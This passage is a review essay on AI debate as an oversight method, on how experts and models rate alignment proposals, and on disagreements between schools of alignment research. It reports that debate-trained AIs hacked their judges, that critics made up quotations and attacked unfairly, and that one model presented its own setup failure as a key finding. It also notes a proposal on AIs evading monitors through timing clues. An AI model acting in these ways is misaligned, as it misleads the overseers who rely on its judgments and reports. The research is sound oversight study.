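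Elasky and colleagues suggest checking in advance whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge will verify the critic's claims. Their evidence comes from only five pairs of models, so they treat the condition as a hypothesis. In the online discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge*, they acknowledged that a critic from the same family of models as the judge may miss the same mistakes. Developers can run the check on programming problems, where they know the correct answers, but they couldn't measure in the same way whether a critic is better than the judge at recognising a bad alignment agenda.

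### Advisers that cooperate

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* reports an average gain of 12.9 percentage points for cooperation over debate. The researchers used difficult multiple-choice questions on which two AI advisers disagreed and one was right. In the cooperative version, the advisers looked for the point their disagreement depended on and could change their answers. In the debate version, each had to keep defending its first answer.

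| Help the judge received | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who argued separately | 57.0% |
| Two advisers who cooperated | 62.1% |

Debate was much better than no help, but worse than two advisers who never saw each other's arguments.

The result for cooperation is not very informative about the judges, though. GPT-4o-mini, one of the two weak models that served as judges, accepted the advisers' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, relying on their agreement rather than assessing their arguments. Always choosing the more accurate adviser's answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than any method tested.

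A judge this trusting would not protect against advisers that shared a hidden aim. Cooperation also lost its advantage with more capable judges. Debate did about three points better than cooperation with the strongest judges in one set of tests.

### Training AIs through debate

Testing debate as a training method requires a different kind of experiment. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates and found that this made judges more accurate. The judges again couldn't see the text under discussion. Researchers have since started to measure whether the trained models themselves give better answers.

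In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used debate to train an AI on competition-style mathematics problems. The AI played both solver and critic, and the judge was a weaker model that did not change during training. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes were in favour, for example, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

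Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that imitated the judge or a critic.

With a critic, the solver reached 74.7% accuracy and stayed near that level. Without one, it peaked at 72.6% before declining. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

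(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Two percentage points is a small gain. It matters more that accuracy stayed high, because a company training an AI on questions without known answers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early tests it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate. The researchers fixed this by limiting criticisms to 50 to 150 words, but this kind of limit could also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Instructing the critic to be honest made no lasting difference, because the rewards still favoured attacking every solution. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic routinely made up quotations. Kenton and colleagues think that AIs trained through debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

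In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic using the correct answers. It learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately, but when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved slowly. They suspect the judge was too stubborn or inconsistent for the critic to learn from. Wentworth had worried that judges would dismiss a correct explanation of a flaw, and something like this may have happened here.

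In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment as a step toward training better automated alignment researchers. With a weak judge, debate made the solver's answers more accurate than consultancy did, but less accurate than training on the correct answers did. The critic also learned to condemn every solution in strong language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In longer debates, the critic first said that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

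The solver could keep improving because training compared several attempts at the same problem. If the critic's attacks lower the reward for all the attempts by a similar amount, correct ones can still earn more than incorrect ones. A developer who only wants a better solver might tolerate this, but a research director using the debate to decide what to fund would be relying on a critic that calls everything wrong.

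Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic for false objections, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these fixes would last or whether the critic would find subtler tricks. They trained each version only once, and they put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for consultancy.

It isn't settled whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* describes an experiment that replaced training with selection, which takes less compute. An AI wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, and the researchers selected the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions this way lowered their accuracy, because the judge mistakenly favored some wrong ones. Adding a critic prevented this, but also selecting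 the most effective criticisms brought no significant further gain.

In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary tests, by contrast, critics that did not learn alongside the solver worked no better than no critic. Picking the best of 10 or 20 attempts puts much less pressure on a critic than a full training run, in which the solver has time to learn what the critic misses. Arcadia Alignment accepts that training the critic may matter under more pressure. Its main tests used only 28 problems, so they could also have missed a small benefit.

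Guan and Hou (2026) had less success in *When Debate Fails* with prover-estimator debate, which is designed to handle obfuscated arguments. The AIs they trained settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Ordinary training may therefore fail to find the good strategies that the theorem guarantees exist.

### Would the results carry over to alignment research?

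Judges in these experiments did not assess any alignment agendas, research proposals, forecasts or philosophical claims. One statement that Carro and colleagues used looks like a forecast because it concerns how many quantum computers will exist by 2030, but judges only had to decide what the consultancy firm McKinsey had predicted.

Researchers choose questions with known answers because if people change their minds about a disputed question after a debate, nobody can tell whether their judgement has improved. Michael described the usual solution, which is to test whether debate brings non-experts up to the level of experts.

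The non-experts in Carro and colleagues' study are still far from that level. They may also have made mistakes for different reasons than an expert would. Someone who thinks supersonic passenger flights never existed can learn from one sentence that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. Two alignment researchers who disagree about an agenda may know the same facts but draw different conclusions from them. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. If so, debate may help experts less with agendas than it helped non-experts with science questions.

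Experts can, however, check technical objections that non-experts would have to take on trust. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, critics helped only the judges who checked, so an expert might get more out of a good critic than these studies suggest.

The debates were also much shorter than a serious argument about research would be. Those that people read had at most 600 words, which leaves little room for an obfuscated argument with hundreds of steps. A judge's success with such short debates is weak evidence that the judge would succeed with long ones.

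In a closer test, AIs would debate how a real alignment experiment will turn out before anyone runs it. The judge could be an alignment researcher, and the result would show which debater was right. For example, the AIs could debate whether training a model to admit cheating will still work on a kind of cheating it has never seen. Researchers could repeat this for many experiments and compare the judges' predictions after the debates with those they had made alone. This would test debate on research questions with expert judges, but only on questions that an experiment can answer.

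## How well do researchers and models judge alignment proposals now?

Most proposals are never carried out, so researchers can't use outcomes to measure how well people and AIs judge them. *TastyBench* (2025) tested whether models could predict how quickly papers would gain citations. The models did badly, but citations are probably a flawed measure of quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead measured how often experienced researchers agree about which of two AI safety proposals is better, and how often AI models predict the researchers' choice.

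### Scoring 135 AI-written proposals

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Redwood Research wrote for a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have led to those proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. For each question, Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals. A series of AI filters, with some human feedback, reduced these to three for each of 45 questions.

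One of the new proposals was to measure whether clues such as how long each response takes help an AI evade a system that monitors it. Safety testers usually assume that an AI trying to evade the monitor has information only about how the system works, but an AI inside the system might also detect these other clues.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals. A score of 1 meant a typical AI-written idea, and 5 meant something a full-time alignment researcher might suggest. Four researchers, each working alone, scored each set of three proposals and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their answers. They had about six minutes per proposal alone and four more for discussion.

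Baig and colleagues measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the researchers in the other pair. Before discussion, the preferences matched 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The proposals may have been unusually hard to tell apart. More than 70% of the scores were 2 or 3, and the AI filters had already removed the proposals that looked weakest. But a company choosing among AI-written proposals would probably filter them too, so its reviewers would face similarly close choices.

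### What discussion changed

Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose from 53% for all judgements before discussion to 68% for only the confident judgements afterwards. This rise combines the effects of discussion and filtering by confidence, and discussion looks less helpful when the two are separated.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
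| Weak | 56% (109 comparisons) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

After discussion alone, agreement fell from 53% to 49% across all judgements. It rose by nine points among confident judgements, but with so few comparisons this could easily be chance. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 confident comparisons after discussion, and the others agreed with that researcher only 62% of the time. The researchers also rated their confidence again after discussion, so the confident judgements before and after cover partly different proposals.

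Discussion may have helped the researchers recognise which of their judgements were reliable, without improving their judgement overall. Before they talked, agreement was 59% for confident judgements and about 52% for the rest. Afterwards, it was 68% and about 44%. If this effect is real, a research director could act on the judgements people still feel confident about after discussion and treat the rest as undecided. Most would stay undecided, since only about a fifth of comparisons involved strong confidence.

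Baig and colleagues also checked whether averaging partners' scores would work as well as discussion. They took the confident judgements from before the discussion and averaged each researcher's scores with their partner's. Agreement was 57%, so they concluded that discussion adds something that averaging doesn't, though this comparison used only 44 judgements.

A forceful researcher could also persuade a partner without being right. That would make the partners agree with each other, but it wouldn't by itself make them agree with the other pair, who talked separately. Such persuasion is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in agreement among confident judgements. But both pairs may have found the same bad argument convincing, and measuring agreement can't rule this out.

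### Choosing 92 clear pairs

To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher with strong confidence after discussion had scored at least two points apart. They included pairs written for different questions, which gave them many more to choose from. One proposal appeared in 40 of the resulting 166 pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

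Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the preferences in this final set 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. In those cases, the team drew a score for each proposal at random from researchers who had not discussed it with the researcher who gave the preference, and compared the two scores. A more conventional estimate, based on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, is 83%. Agreement was only about 70% on the 52 pairs left after excluding the four most common proposals.

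By coincidence, the two NeurIPS committees also agreed 77% of the time. Chance agreement is lower here, at 50%, but these pairs are much easier to judge than a normal set of submissions because one expert had already seen a large difference between the proposals in each pair. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences, so the test partly measures how well models predict that person's taste.

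### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
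| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer its question | 5% |
| Other causes | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, unclear writing or unfamiliarity with earlier work. An AI critic could help with these even if it had poor research taste. It could quote a sentence the judge had overlooked or name a paper that had already answered the question, and the judge could quickly check either one.

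A small experiment might settle some of the disagreements about whether a technique will generalise, but not those about how future AIs will behave. Disagreements about what to value may remain however long people argue. In one discussion, one researcher defended a proposal as a simple and necessary first step, while the other considered it unoriginal. They understood each other's reasons, but neither changed their ranking. Someone judging a debate between them would still have to decide how much originality matters.

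### Can AI models predict the researchers' choices?

Baig and colleagues gave 19 models the pairs and the researchers' scoring instructions, and asked which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst, at 41%. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 was narrowly above this range, and with 19 models there is a fair chance that one would do so by luck. However, its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, which suggests that it was doing more than guessing.

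Some models that do well on other tests did not do well on this one, including Claude Opus 5, which scored 51%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 48%. The ranking depended on the instructions. When Baig and colleagues asked the models for their own opinions instead of a prediction, Opus 5 agreed with the researchers 62% of the time, slightly more often than Fable 5 did.

The gap between models and people is uncertain too. On the 52 pairs without the most common proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and people about 70%. The people had also discussed the proposals, while each model judged alone. Newer models may do better than the ones in this study, which all came out by July 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record in November on an index of general AI ability.

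One of the models' mistakes was to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, which the instructions had told both researchers and models not to do. This was the main reason in 42% of the models' explanations when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when the questions were different.

| Fable 5's accuracy | With the questions | Without the questions |
|---|---|---|
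| Proposals for different questions (74 pairs) | 69% | 61% |
| Proposals for the same question (18 pairs) | 31% | 47% |

Fable 5's 69% is close to the researchers' 76% on the same kind of pair. But a company will often want to compare several answers to one question, and the models did worst on those comparisons. If the company used such a model as a judge when training an AI researcher, the AI could learn to write proposals that closely echo the question.

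In another test, five models judged which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. Their overall preferences closely followed their judgments of importance, but those judgments correlated only weakly with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty correlated better with the researchers' choices (0.36 to 0.51) but had almost no connection with the models' own overall preferences. The models therefore seem able to detect something researchers care about, but give it little weight in their overall choices. A research director might learn more by asking an AI whether an idea is new than by asking whether it is good.

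Opus 4.6, which wrote and filtered the proposals, scored only 45%. The filtering may partly explain this, since a model that has already discarded the proposals it considers weak has little basis for choosing among the rest.

AI-written proposals can already pass as human ones. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two in the real selection for Anthropic's fellowship without telling the selectors. The two were their favourites from 40 proposals written by a different AI system. The proposals ranked 37th and last out of 74, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them. Baig and colleagues think this partly shows that AIs can produce good proposals and partly shows the limits of a quick review.

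### Judging conceptual arguments

All the proposals in *TASTE* were for empirical research. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to covering conceptual research. It contains 951 objections to positions in subjects such as AI safety, decision theory and ethics, with expert ratings of how good each objection is.

Cooper and colleagues argue that people can judge an objection more easily than the position it attacks. For example, philosophers who disagree about whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory can still agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant if the author has limited the claim to finite cases.

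One of their examples is an argument that claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the second premise already contains a moral claim, since calling all her beliefs true includes her moral ones. Three experts scored this correct objection between 0.95 and 1 out of 1. They gave 0, 0 and 0.05 to the objection that the first premise contains the moral claim, which is wrong because that premise only reports what she believes.

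Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken objection 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness. In a debate, a judge like this would reward a critic for a false objection. The error in the objection is obvious once someone explains it, so a second AI might have corrected the judge.

More capable models agreed with the experts more often, but letting a model reason before answering typically didn't help. These results are from 2025, and current models may be considerably better. The scores may also overstate the models' understanding, because the AI-written objections in the dataset are mostly weak and a model could score well by recognising AI writing. One expert, Cooper, rated all but five of the objections, so a high score mainly shows agreement with one person.

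Judging individual objections well would help in a debate, but the judge of an alignment agenda also has to weigh the objections against one another. Two experts could agree that an objection is correct and important but still disagree about whether the agenda deserves funding.

### Judging their own research

A debate may also need AIs to evaluate experiments that they or their copies have run. The research institute Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models met 65% of the requirements for a human employee. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

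In a later round with newer models, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that all six still fell short of the standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general AI ability. The models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

An AI judge with this preference might favour a debater whose writing resembles its own, or choose an AI-written proposal over a better human one. *TASTE* couldn't detect such a bias, because the same model wrote all the proposals. A company could test for it by having the judge compare human and AI work whose quality experts have already assessed.

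An AI therefore seems unreliable at checking its own research, which is a reason to use a separate critic, ideally from a different model family. A critic could have found GPT-6 Astra's mistake by looking at the empty answers, and a person could have confirmed it from the records.

AI critics may be more useful for questioning a study's design than for deciding whether the study is worth doing. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI-designed studies with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. This weakness may not extend to every field, since Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses contending that AI now directs its own experimental research better than human experts can. In a debate about an alignment proposal, a company could already ask an AI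 critic to look for missing control groups and badly chosen measurements, but it has much less reason to trust the critic's opinion that another question matters more.

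## Can a judge settle a debate between rival schools of alignment research?

Human alignment researchers also disagree about which questions matter most. Some just have different tastes, but others belong to schools with different ideas of what the alignment problem is.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described this situation in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He used the word "paradigm" for an achievement that everyone in a field builds on and that shows them which problems are worth solving and what a solution looks like. People who studied electricity in the early eighteenth century had no paradigm. One school treated attraction as the basic effect and repulsion as a side effect. Another thought the two were equally basic, and a third was mainly interested in how electricity runs through conductors. Each school explained its favourite experiments well and struggled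 with the rest. The schools united only after Benjamin Franklin and his successors explained nearly all the effects with one theory.

Scientists can agree on the measurements and still disagree about whether anyone has solved the problem. Newton's law of gravity predicted how the planets move, but some critics thought he had explained nothing because he couldn't say how one body pulls on another across empty space. Kuhn thought arguments between such camps tend to be circular, because each side uses its own standards to defend those standards.

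Leike saw a similar problem in alignment. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he wrote that the community "largely disagrees about whether any conceptual piece constitutes real progress". He thought the best available measure was whether other researchers saw progress, but considered it pretty flawed. He also wrote that conceptual insights are shaky without theorems or experiments to support them, a standard that not every school accepts.

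### What the schools disagree about

Agent foundations is the theoretical, often mathematical, study of what it means to have and pursue goals. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long associated with this approach. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he argued that working out how to aim a very capable AI at anything is harder than deciding where to aim it. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities extend to many new areas but its alignment doesn't carry over in the same way. Methods that had kept it aligned until then would probably fail. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares reviewed other people's research proposals to explain why he thought the field was neglecting this problem. He said he was pessimistic largely because almost nobody was working on the challenges he considered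 central.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained model. They worry that behaviour alone may not show whether a model behaves well because it has good aims or because it has noticed that it is being tested. They count it as progress when they can explain how part of a model helps produce an answer and correctly predict the effect of altering that part.

People who train current models look for failures they can measure and reduce. In Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures, progress means better safety scores that also hold up on a larger model and in an automated audit. Another post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog sets the harder goal of understanding alignment well enough to be confident that training worked when it appears to have worked.

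These differences affect how people would interpret the same result. Suppose a company has trained models to admit when they cheat, and the training has worked on every model it has tried.

| School | Central problem | Likely view of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Giving an AI aims that survive a large jump in ability | Minor, without a theory of why the honesty would last |
| Interpretability | Finding out why a model behaves as it does | Promising, but someone should find out what changed inside the model |
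| Training current models | Reducing failures in ways that hold up on new tests and models | Real progress |

The table is simplified, since many researchers don't fit neatly into one school. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, is very pessimistic about people's ability to judge alignment research but makes an exception for interpretability. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that in this kind of work "you can actually see the results and verify that they're good results". *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) criticises researchers at both ends of the table, saying that many do theory with little connection to real models, while others work on methods that will predictably fail on AIs more capable than people.

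In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people may get only one chance with the first AI that could take over, but he thought they could still learn a lot from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers still dispute this. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. But *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) argues that alignment could still be as difficult as the Apollo programme, and that people have seen little evidence against this. These researchers had broadly similar models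 to look at, but they disagree about how much the good behaviour of those models reveals about later ones.

### How the choice of judge can decide the debate

In a debate about training models to admit cheating, the AIs might narrow their disagreement to whether a trend across existing models is good evidence about a much more capable one. A judge who trains current models might accept that it is, because similar trends have held before, but a judge who expects a sharp left turn would reject it, because the trend would also look steady before a sudden break. Both judges could follow the arguments and apply their own standards correctly, so the verdict would depend on which judge the company picked.

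An alignment MVP has to match top human experts, and Carlsmith recognises that this raises the question "according to who?" He points out that people could ask the same about physics, since some believe the Earth is flat. But physicists largely agree on who the experts are and how to settle a dispute with someone who rejects their results.

Training would make the choice of judge matter more. Suppose an AI can defend its proposals in two ways. An argument from trends persuades 90% of judges who train current models and 20% of judges from agent foundations. A more cautious argument persuades 60% of both groups. If four fifths of the company's judges train current models, the argument from trends will succeed 76% of the time:

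0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

The AI will therefore learn to argue from trends. With equal numbers of judges from each school, that argument would succeed only 55% of the time, and the AI would learn the cautious argument instead, even though the trends were the same. An AI judge trained to imitate the company's human judges would learn the same preference they have and apply it in far more debates.

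### Would a mixed jury help?

Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggested diverse juries as a defence against judge hacking, since an argument that exploits one juror's weakness may fail with the others. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they warn that a larger jury won't help if its members share a bias. They also leave open how to use jurors' confidence, how varied a jury should be, whether jurors should talk to each other, and whether people and AIs should serve together.

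In early experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion after the debate raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven varied AI judges. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, which could be chance. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%, and judges in the minority changed their answers far more often than those in the majority (54% against 5%). Human judges were more accurate when they were confident. Overall, 61% of their judgements were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of their judgements met that threshold.

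These results favour varied jurors who don't have to agree, but another result is less encouraging for rival schools. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the debate raised accuracy from 91% to 97% among judges told to start with a true belief and lowered it from 11% to 4% among those told to start with a false one, although both groups heard the same arguments. Human judges with false beliefs did improve, and the AIs may only have been following instructions. But a company should still check whether judges from different schools also move apart, because a debate that made each side more certain would make their dispute harder to settle.

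AI jurors also tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between their errors, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. For juries of Qwen3 models, it was between 0.94 and 0.97 on one test. A standard formula estimates how many independent jurors *n* correlated ones are worth, where ρ is the correlation:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

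Seven jurors with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to only about 1.04 independent jurors. Juries of MiniMax models had lower correlations, about 0.7, but seven of those jurors would still be equivalent to only about 1.3 independent jurors. Mixing models from different developers did not make the errors independent when all the models received the same prompt.

Even if jurors' errors are independent, they can cancel out only if the question has a right answer. *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda on human judgement, proposes studying discussion among judges and votes weighted by confidence. It assumes that each piece of AI work has a true quality that people could in principle know. That assumption is reasonable for computer code but harder to apply to a dispute over whether an unexplained improvement counts as progress.

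*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists contested values and limited expertise as separate obstacles to supervising AI. More jurors could make up for gaps in one another's expertise, but they can't decide whose standards the company should use.

The company would also have to decide how many seats each school gets. If it allocated seats by the number of researchers, the majority would always win. Soares complains that almost nobody works on the central problem, so his side would lose the vote even if he were right. Equal seats would protect small schools, but then someone would have to decide which groups count as schools.

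### Reporting the verdicts separately

A company could avoid the vote by reporting each school's verdict. All three schools might accept that training makes models admit cheating more often, while only the people who train models accept that it will still do so in much more capable models. The research director would then know which part of the proposal depends on a disputed assumption. Irving and colleagues suggested that if people judge some questions better than others, it may be enough to know which ones they can't judge confidently. A split between schools would be a useful warning that a question is one of these.

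Training needs a single score, though, and the company could use the lowest approval rate from any school. In the earlier example, the argument from trends would score 20% and the cautious one 60%, so the AI would learn to make the cautious argument no matter how many judges came from each school. But this gives every school a veto. Judges who think experiments on current models reveal nothing about later ones could give almost every empirical proposal a low score, and the AI would get little guidance on which ones were better.

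### Looking only for the crux

The two AIs could try to find the claim that causes the schools to disagree, instead of arguing about who is right. The judge would only have to confirm that each school would change its conclusion if it changed its mind about that claim. People from both schools could check this themselves, so the verdict would depend much less on the judge's own school.

Wentworth tried something similar in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He pictured two people's beliefs as computer programs that are identical except for one setting, which changes many of their outputs. He chose the setting he and Christiano already disagreed about, how easy it is to check solutions. He thinks it also explains their disagreements about how well large organisations work and how sudden AI progress will be. One reader pointed out that such a wide-ranging difference should produce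 many disagreements testable today.

The attempt also shows the limits of finding a crux. Wentworth was guessing at Christiano's views, and he thought Christiano was almost certainly wrong about the crux. Christiano's own list of disagreements with Yudkowsky was long, so there may not be a single crux. If the crux is whether a sharp left turn will happen, people may be unable to test it until the AI in question exists. Finding a crux is most useful when it leads to an experiment the company can run before then.

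### Judging an agenda by its own goals

Leike suggested another way to get past the disagreement. He asked whether critics of his plan would be impressed if an automated researcher wrote papers on embedded agency that researchers in that area considered real progress. Embedded agency is a topic in agent foundations about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Similarly, he said that other researchers may doubt he is measuring the right things in his own work, but they can still check whether his results are improving.

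A debate with this narrower aim could work well. The judge would come from the school the work belongs to, and the critic would have to show that the work fails by that school's standards. This would catch an agenda that keeps missing its own targets, and it would stop one school from dismissing another's work without understanding it. But a small group of specialists might be too generous to work that makes their subject look important. The company would still have to divide its chips among agendas that are all succeeding on their own terms, just as each school of electrical research before Franklin could have reported steady progress on its favourite effects.

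Asking judges for conditional verdicts would help a little. A judge who expects a sharp left turn could still assess whether a method would work if none happened. The director could then fund the method and treat the chance of a sharp left turn as a separate risk, but no school's judges could settle how large that risk is.

### Would better critics bring the schools together?

Optimists can reply that today's disagreements are weak evidence of what judges could do with help from capable AIs. Alignment is a young field, and its researchers often argue in blog comments when they have time between other work. An AI critic could read everything both sides have written, notice when the two sides use a word differently, and design experiments that neither had thought of. A commenter on Wentworth's post expected Christiano to accept that the current disagreement is a problem but argue that superhuman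 debaters would reduce it enough.

Researchers can already test some ideas about deceptive AI that were once purely theoretical. Critics that speed up this move from theory to testing could turn some disputes between schools into ordinary empirical questions, as Franklin's theory did for electricity.

Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the same disagreements. He says that he and Christiano are both honest, yet after ten years of argument "people can't figure out who's right". He expects people to do worse when the arguments come from AIs that think very differently from them and may be lying. Carlsmith also worries that if the disagreement would continue even after far more research, some of the people making critical decisions could stay wrong however much good work the AIs produced.

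Researchers could test the optimists' reply by giving judges from several schools the same disputes, and varying how much time the judges have and how capable their AI critics are. If more time and better critics bring the verdicts closer together, lack of time and help was probably part of the reason the judges disagreed. The disputes should include some that a later experiment will settle, because the judges could all converge on the wrong answer. If the judges converged only on those disputes, and stayed as divided as before on whether current models are a good guide to much more capable ones, the company would still have to choose a school, even with better critics.

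## Did long human debates on alignment strategy bring agreement?

People have argued about alignment strategy for months at a time, sometimes with moderators and pay. None of these debates brought the two sides to agreement. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* called human debate about alignment the closest thing anyone can observe today to AIs debating it. The longest debates were about how dangerous AI is and how suddenly it will become powerful, rather than which project to fund, but people's choice of research agenda depends heavily on both questions.

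### Yudkowsky against Hanson, Ngo and Christiano

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky held a debate that thousands of blog readers followed, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. They disagreed about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, with many people building on one another's inventions over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself could quickly pull far ahead of everyone else. Neither persuaded the other, and in 2021 Yudkowsky was having much the same argument with Christiano.

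The 2021 debates were more organised. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set up channels on the chat service Discord and published the transcripts. Soares moderated the first debate, between Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, and he and Ngo wrote summaries as it went along. Eight other researchers joined later conversations.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how hard alignment is. Rohin Shah, another participant, summarised the debate in the Alignment Newsletter (2022). Yudkowsky argued that an AI capable enough to prevent a catastrophe would have to be very good at planning towards goals, and that training wouldn't control which goals it had. Ngo thought less dangerous AIs, such as ones that do alignment research, might be enough. The plan to automate alignment research was therefore part of their disagreement.

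Yudkowsky and Ngo spent much of their debate on whether ideas like "consequentialism", which here means choosing actions for their expected results, describe real AIs well. According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, Yudkowsky defended these ideas as useful abstractions, while Ngo thought they were wrong or at least messier to apply than Yudkowsky believed. Ngo had spent so much of the debate questioning Yudkowsky's case that he afterwards set out his own in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He started by observing that AIs had solved challenges such as chess with far less general ability than people had expected. Yudkowsky could accept this about chess without accepting it about an AI that does original research, and in 2021 there was no such AI to examine.

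Yudkowsky's debate with Christiano began with Yudkowsky commenting live on Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, according to their transcript. Christiano expected AI to have large effects on the world well before anyone built a superintelligence. The debate lasted more than two months and turned to near-term predictions, because these might show whose view was better without either having to concede the argument.

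### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky named several developments he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI, or the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano replied that he didn't expect to see many such programmers, or such an expensive AI before people had already faced the risk of misalignment. So after years of argument, Yudkowsky still misjudged what Christiano would predict. Christiano was willing to bet on fast economic growth, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only when the end of the world was already close.

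Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a question to bet on, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students write proofs for six hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" for gold and never gave a more exact figure, so Christiano used 16%.

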